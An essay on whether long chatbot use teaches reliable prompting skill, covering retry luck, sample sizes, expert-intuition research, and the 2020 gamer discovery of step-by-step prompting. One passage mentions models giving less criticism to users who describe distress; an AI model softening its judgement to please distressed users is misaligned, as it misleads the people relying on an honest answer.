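In a study of *Promptor* (2023), a tool that writes prompts for designers, one designer noticed that the same prompt could give different results, and often tried several prompts before getting a satisfactory result. If results vary that much, the last prompt may have worked by chance.

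When GPT-3 failed, the essayist Gwern (2020) reported nearly always finding a prompt and settings that eventually worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine". But if every attempt has a 20% chance of success whatever its wording, ten attempts will produce at least one success 89% of the time.

Gwern, who was mainly arguing about what GPT-3 could do, wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." This is sound for tasks that a model can't complete by luck. One working program shows that the model can write such a program, but not that the final wording of the prompt made success more likely. On a question with four options, one right answer in ten tries doesn't even show knowledge, since ten random guesses will include a right one 94% of the time.

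### How many prompts a fair count takes

Now suppose that a careful user does compare two wordings and keeps count. The model succeeds on 70% of tasks without the phrase and 73% with it. If every prompt is a different task, the number needed per wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.70\times0.30+0.73\times0.27\big)}{0.03^2}\approx 3{,}550$$

The total is 7,100 prompts, which would take the user almost a year at 20 a day, with every answer checked. The user would also have to choose the wording by tossing a coin, because people who add "This is very important to my career" only when a task is important are comparing different kinds of task as well as different prompts.

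Asking every question both ways would help, but hardly anyone does this. If results varied as much as in the invented test described earlier, about 870 questions would be enough.

Larger effects need far fewer prompts:

| Success without the phrase (%) | Success with it (%) | Prompts needed per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 73 | 3,550 |
| 70 | 80 | 290 |
| 70 | 90 | 60 |
| 18 | 79 | About 10 |

The bottom row is roughly the effect of "Let's think step by step" on the MultiArith word problems in 2022. An attentive user could discover an effect that large in an afternoon. Most of the effects disputed in later tests are only a few points, which is too small for any amount of casual use to reveal.

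Most users don't count how often a trick works. They rely on memory, and they probably remember a dramatic success longer than an ordinary reply. Selective sharing skews the evidence further. If 1,000 people each try a useless phrase on five tasks with a 60% success rate, about 78 of them will succeed on all five. If only those people post about it, a forum will contain about 78 honest reports that the phrase worked every time.

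### When experience becomes skill

Psychologists worked on a similar problem long before chatbots. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Gary Klein studied people with excellent intuition, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed about most of it.

They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with stable links between cues and outcomes, and enough practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses, and commanders see many fires. Public information gives no such signs about a share's future price, so years of trading don't make a trader's hunches reliable. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops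 only under conditions that can be specified.

Kahneman and Klein count poker as a game in which players can learn to recognise good bets, even though a good bet often loses. So the randomness of a model's replies doesn't by itself stop users from learning which prompts work better. Learning this is hard because many effects of wording are small and users often never find out whether an answer was right.

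By these conditions, long use should teach some things about prompts and not others:

| What the wording may change | When the user finds out | Likely result of long use |
|---|---|---|
| Length, layout or language | On reading the reply | Real skill |
| Tone and vocabulary | On reading the reply | Real skill |
| Whether a program runs | On running it | Skill at spotting large effects |
| Accuracy, by a few points | After checking thousands of answers | No skill |
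| Which facts or warnings the reply leaves out | Often never | False confidence |

Someone who asks for a table and gets a paragraph knows at once that the prompt failed. A regular user of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could also have noticed that it wrote far more after Kumar and Dobariya's polite prompt than after their neutral one, but could not have known whether the politeness caused the difference.

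People sometimes learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease and confirmed the hunches.

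Prompting can also be wicked in this sense. An expert role can make a reply deeper and more technical without making it more accurate, and a reader who can't check the facts may take the technical vocabulary as a sign of accuracy. Users who mention their distress while describing a quarrel tend to get less criticism. They may well think the milder reply is a better answer and mention their distress again next time.

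Experts are also usually good at only part of their work. Auditors, for example, may judge hard figures such as accounts receivable well but do much worse with signs of fraud. A heavy user could be excellent at getting the right layout and have no idea whether offering the model a tip works. Success with layouts may still make the user equally confident about tipping.

Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, even among people with the right training. In a study that Kahneman began with Amos Tversky in 1969, experienced statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic experiments. They followed their intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules. A user who feels sure that a phrase works after 30 tries is making the same sort of mistake.

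### Models that change under the user

A link between wording and result also has to last long enough for someone to learn it. Many early users explored GPT-3 by playing AI Dungeon. In August 2020 the game's creator, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, an older and much weaker model. The company did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. The game's main model had also been trained further on a specific dataset.

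Replies improved after the opening exchange because a better model took over. A player might have noticed the improvement and credited a warm-up sentence. No amount of play would have revealed the real cause, because the improvement followed the warm-up every time.

OpenAI's service also changed. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) tested the 2022 version of GPT-3 on questions from 2020. That version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject, and it seemed to vary less. A user who had adopted a phrase in 2020 to keep GPT-3 on topic would have seen good results in 2022 whether or not the phrase still had any effect.

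### How people judge their own prompts

Studies of people at work suggest that many don't compare prompts systematically. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people without AI expertise mostly tried whatever occurred to them and were largely inefficient at completing their tasks.

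*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes a study of 16 people who used AI assistants to get help with software. Some thought the model worked like a search engine and didn't seem to realise that their wording affected the quality of the reply. One participant typed keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Only two participants broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted.

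The participants had guidelines for writing prompts, but some called them "not necessary" and "not useful" because it was faster to keep adjusting their own prompts. The study compares this to the "active user paradox", in which people are too busy using a tool to learn how to use it better. Their choice was partly reasonable, since reading a guide takes time and much published prompting advice doesn't hold up. But adjusting a prompt until the reply looks right causes the retry trap.

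One participant argued that finding the right words was easy, because the model accepted anything and users could always check the reply. An instruction such as "open the Insert menu" is easy to check because it either works or doesn't, but checking is much harder when users ask a question whose answer they don't know.

These studies mostly concern beginners and models from around 2023, and 16 people are too few to show how common a habit is. The two who succeeded may also have been better with software in general. More practice probably helps, though *How to Ask the AI* (2026) says organising prompts precisely can be difficult even for experienced users.

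Researchers could test heavy users directly by showing them pairs of prompts, asking which would score higher on a set of questions, and comparing their predictions with those of beginners. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar study by Philip Tetlock, in which political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Heavy users would probably beat beginners at predicting large effects, such as the effect of adding a definition. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect them to do better than chance at predicting the effects of offering tips or being polite.

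### What players found in 2020

The best argument for learning from heavy use is that players of a text-adventure game found step-by-step prompting before researchers published it. In an April 2026 article for The Atlantic, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'", the journalist Reisner argues that AI companies are copying a trick that gamers on the forum 4chan invented in 2020.

The dates support the main claim:

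- **July 2020.** Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to this month. Users of AI Dungeon and of OpenAI's service found that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, but could solve problems when a fictional character worked through them in dialogue. One such character was Holo, a wolf-girl from an anime series.
- **February 2021.** Reynolds and McDonell credited KaryoKleptid and a writer called Zachary Robertson with dialogues of this kind.
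- **January and May 2022.** Wei and colleagues, then Kojima and colleagues, published the papers that made the method famous, as *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* (2024) sets out.

The 2021 paper is stronger evidence than Gwern's history, because Gwern took part in these discussions and wrote about them afterwards. The paper documented the technique at least 11 months before Wei and colleagues' paper. It credits KaryoKleptid and Robertson by name, so the link to 4chan depends on Reisner's reporting.

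The claim that the players "invented AI reasoning" is overstated, though. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* cites 2017 work on training models with written explanations. The players showed that a pretrained model could work through a problem with only a prompt. Training models to reason without being prompted to came later and took a lot of further work.

Robertson's own post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, shows what the discovery looked like at the time. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The opening question in AI Dungeon already told the model that the answer had two steps. The model failed to explain the first step properly but recovered after more prompting. Robertson then used one copy of the model to return the next number in the list and another to keep the running total. This setup managed simple sums but struggled with large ones, and a full run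 took two retries.

A reader pasted in the opening question and got a useless reply. Robertson answered that the reader had probably given up too soon and should have responded with more information. That was good advice, perhaps because the first reply came from GPT-2, a possibility neither of them mentioned.

Another commenter expected the most widely shared examples to be those where the human's contribution was hardest to see. Robertson's prompts did contain a lot of help. They also took persistence, since Robertson nearly quit several times.

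The players succeeded under conditions close to those that Kahneman and Klein describe. Anyone with a calculator could check an answer immediately. GPT-3 got most of these sums wrong without the dialogue, which gave the players a clear baseline, and the effect was large enough to see in a few attempts. None of these conditions holds when a user offers a $200 tip in a request for an essay. This difference helps explain why communities of users produced both a major discovery and a good deal of superstition.

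We can't work out how often the players' tricks succeeded from one famous success, because nobody recorded how many other tricks they believed in. But later tests largely support some of their early advice, such as the warning against irrelevant details and the observation that prompts don't transfer between models, both from Gwern's *GPT 3*.

The discovery also spread poorly. In their account of how prompt engineering began, Battle and Gollapudi credit Wei and colleagues, even for the instruction "Think step by step", which Kojima and colleagues introduced. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, dates the method's discovery to 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and takes the delay as a sign that nobody can reliably evaluate a model's abilities before release. The players needed only about two months to find it, which is somewhat less worrying. But their finding did little good while most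 researchers hadn't heard of it.

### What benchmarks leave out

Heavy users can also argue that the tests measure the wrong thing. Most benchmarks count correct answers to short questions, while people want a readable letter, a funny poem or a plan that fits their circumstances. If a phrase improves those, a test on school maths won't detect it.

Gwern made a version of this argument about GPT-3. It was hard to say what a better benchmark score meant for fiction, so Gwern judged the models by how many samples one had to read to find one worth showing. The number was 50 to 100 for poems by the largest GPT-2 model, and about five, sometimes three, for GPT-3 with a good prompt. This measure fits the task better than a multiple-choice exam does, and the change was too large to miss.

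The argument is partly right, because expert roles do improve style and depth in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. But it applies only to beliefs about such qualities. If a test finds that a tip doesn't produce more correct answers, nicer prose is not evidence that it does.

Users who judge quality rather than accuracy still need a comparison. If adding a phrase to the prompt raised the share of poems worth showing from one in five to one in four, a user would need about 1,090 poems per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The user also knows which prompt contained the phrase, and may read those poems more generously.

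A blind comparison solves the last problem with little effort. The user generates 20 pairs of replies, prompting once with the phrase and once without it for each pair. Someone else shuffles each pair, and the user picks the better reply before looking at the prompts. If the phrase made no difference, the user would pick the reply prompted with it 15 or more times in only about one in 50 such tests. If that reply was better four times in five, the user would pick it 15 or more times in about 80% of tests. A user would learn more about a large effect on style from a few hours of this than from months of normal use.

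Users have a better complaint about benchmarks, which is that the researchers' own prompts may be bad. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on translation from French to English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. None of these prompts included solved examples:

| Prompt | Smaller GPT-3 model | Larger GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|
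| OpenAI's prompt, as Reynolds and McDonell reproduced it | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The "masterful French translator" | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The experienced users' prompts scored much higher than OpenAI's, so the published score had underestimated the model. But with the larger model, two plain labels did as well as the prompt describing a masterful translator, so the role prompt may have worked for reasons unrelated to the word "masterful."

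### Knowing that, knowing when and knowing why

A user may know that a wording works without knowing when or why. A fair comparison on one model and one kind of task can show that it works, but showing when it works requires repeating the comparison on many models and tasks. Explaining why requires testing prompts that remove or replace one part at a time. For example, Kojima and colleagues tried replacing "Let's think step by step" with a remark about a beautiful day.

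*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* makes a related distinction. Exploratory prompting looks for new behaviour, prompting studies vary the wording in a structured way to confirm a hypothesis, and prompt engineering looks for the best prompt for one job without trying to explain why it works. Heavy use is mostly exploration and engineering. It can produce an excellent prompt for a weekly report without showing whether any phrase in that prompt would help someone else.

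Experience most easily misleads people about when a trick helps, because each person sees only some models and tasks. Gwern wrote that written reasoning seemed to help only models with more than about 80 billion parameters. That was a fair reading of the evidence from early models, but Llama-3.1-8B, a tenth of that size, later gained 14.1 points from the phrase. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* describes how early explorers of GPT-4 reported a range of striking abilities, and later studies found odd limits to some of them. For instance, the model could decode a message in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding one.

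Researchers also knew that prompts with written steps worked before they knew why. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* says that designing such prompts "feels more like art than science". A handful of examples worked, but nobody systematically understood which parts were essential.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* points out that an experimenter can go back to the same model and change one detail, which psychologists can't do with a human subject who remembers the first attempt. A heavy user can test a favourite prompt the same way, by deleting one phrase at a time and comparing the results on fresh tasks.

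Knowing why a trick works matters most when models change. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* quoted a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. Recurrent depth generally means running some of the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Users can't tell from past success alone whether asking for steps will help such a model. If they know that written steps help partly by giving a model more passes through its layers, they can predict that this one will need them less, and test that prediction.
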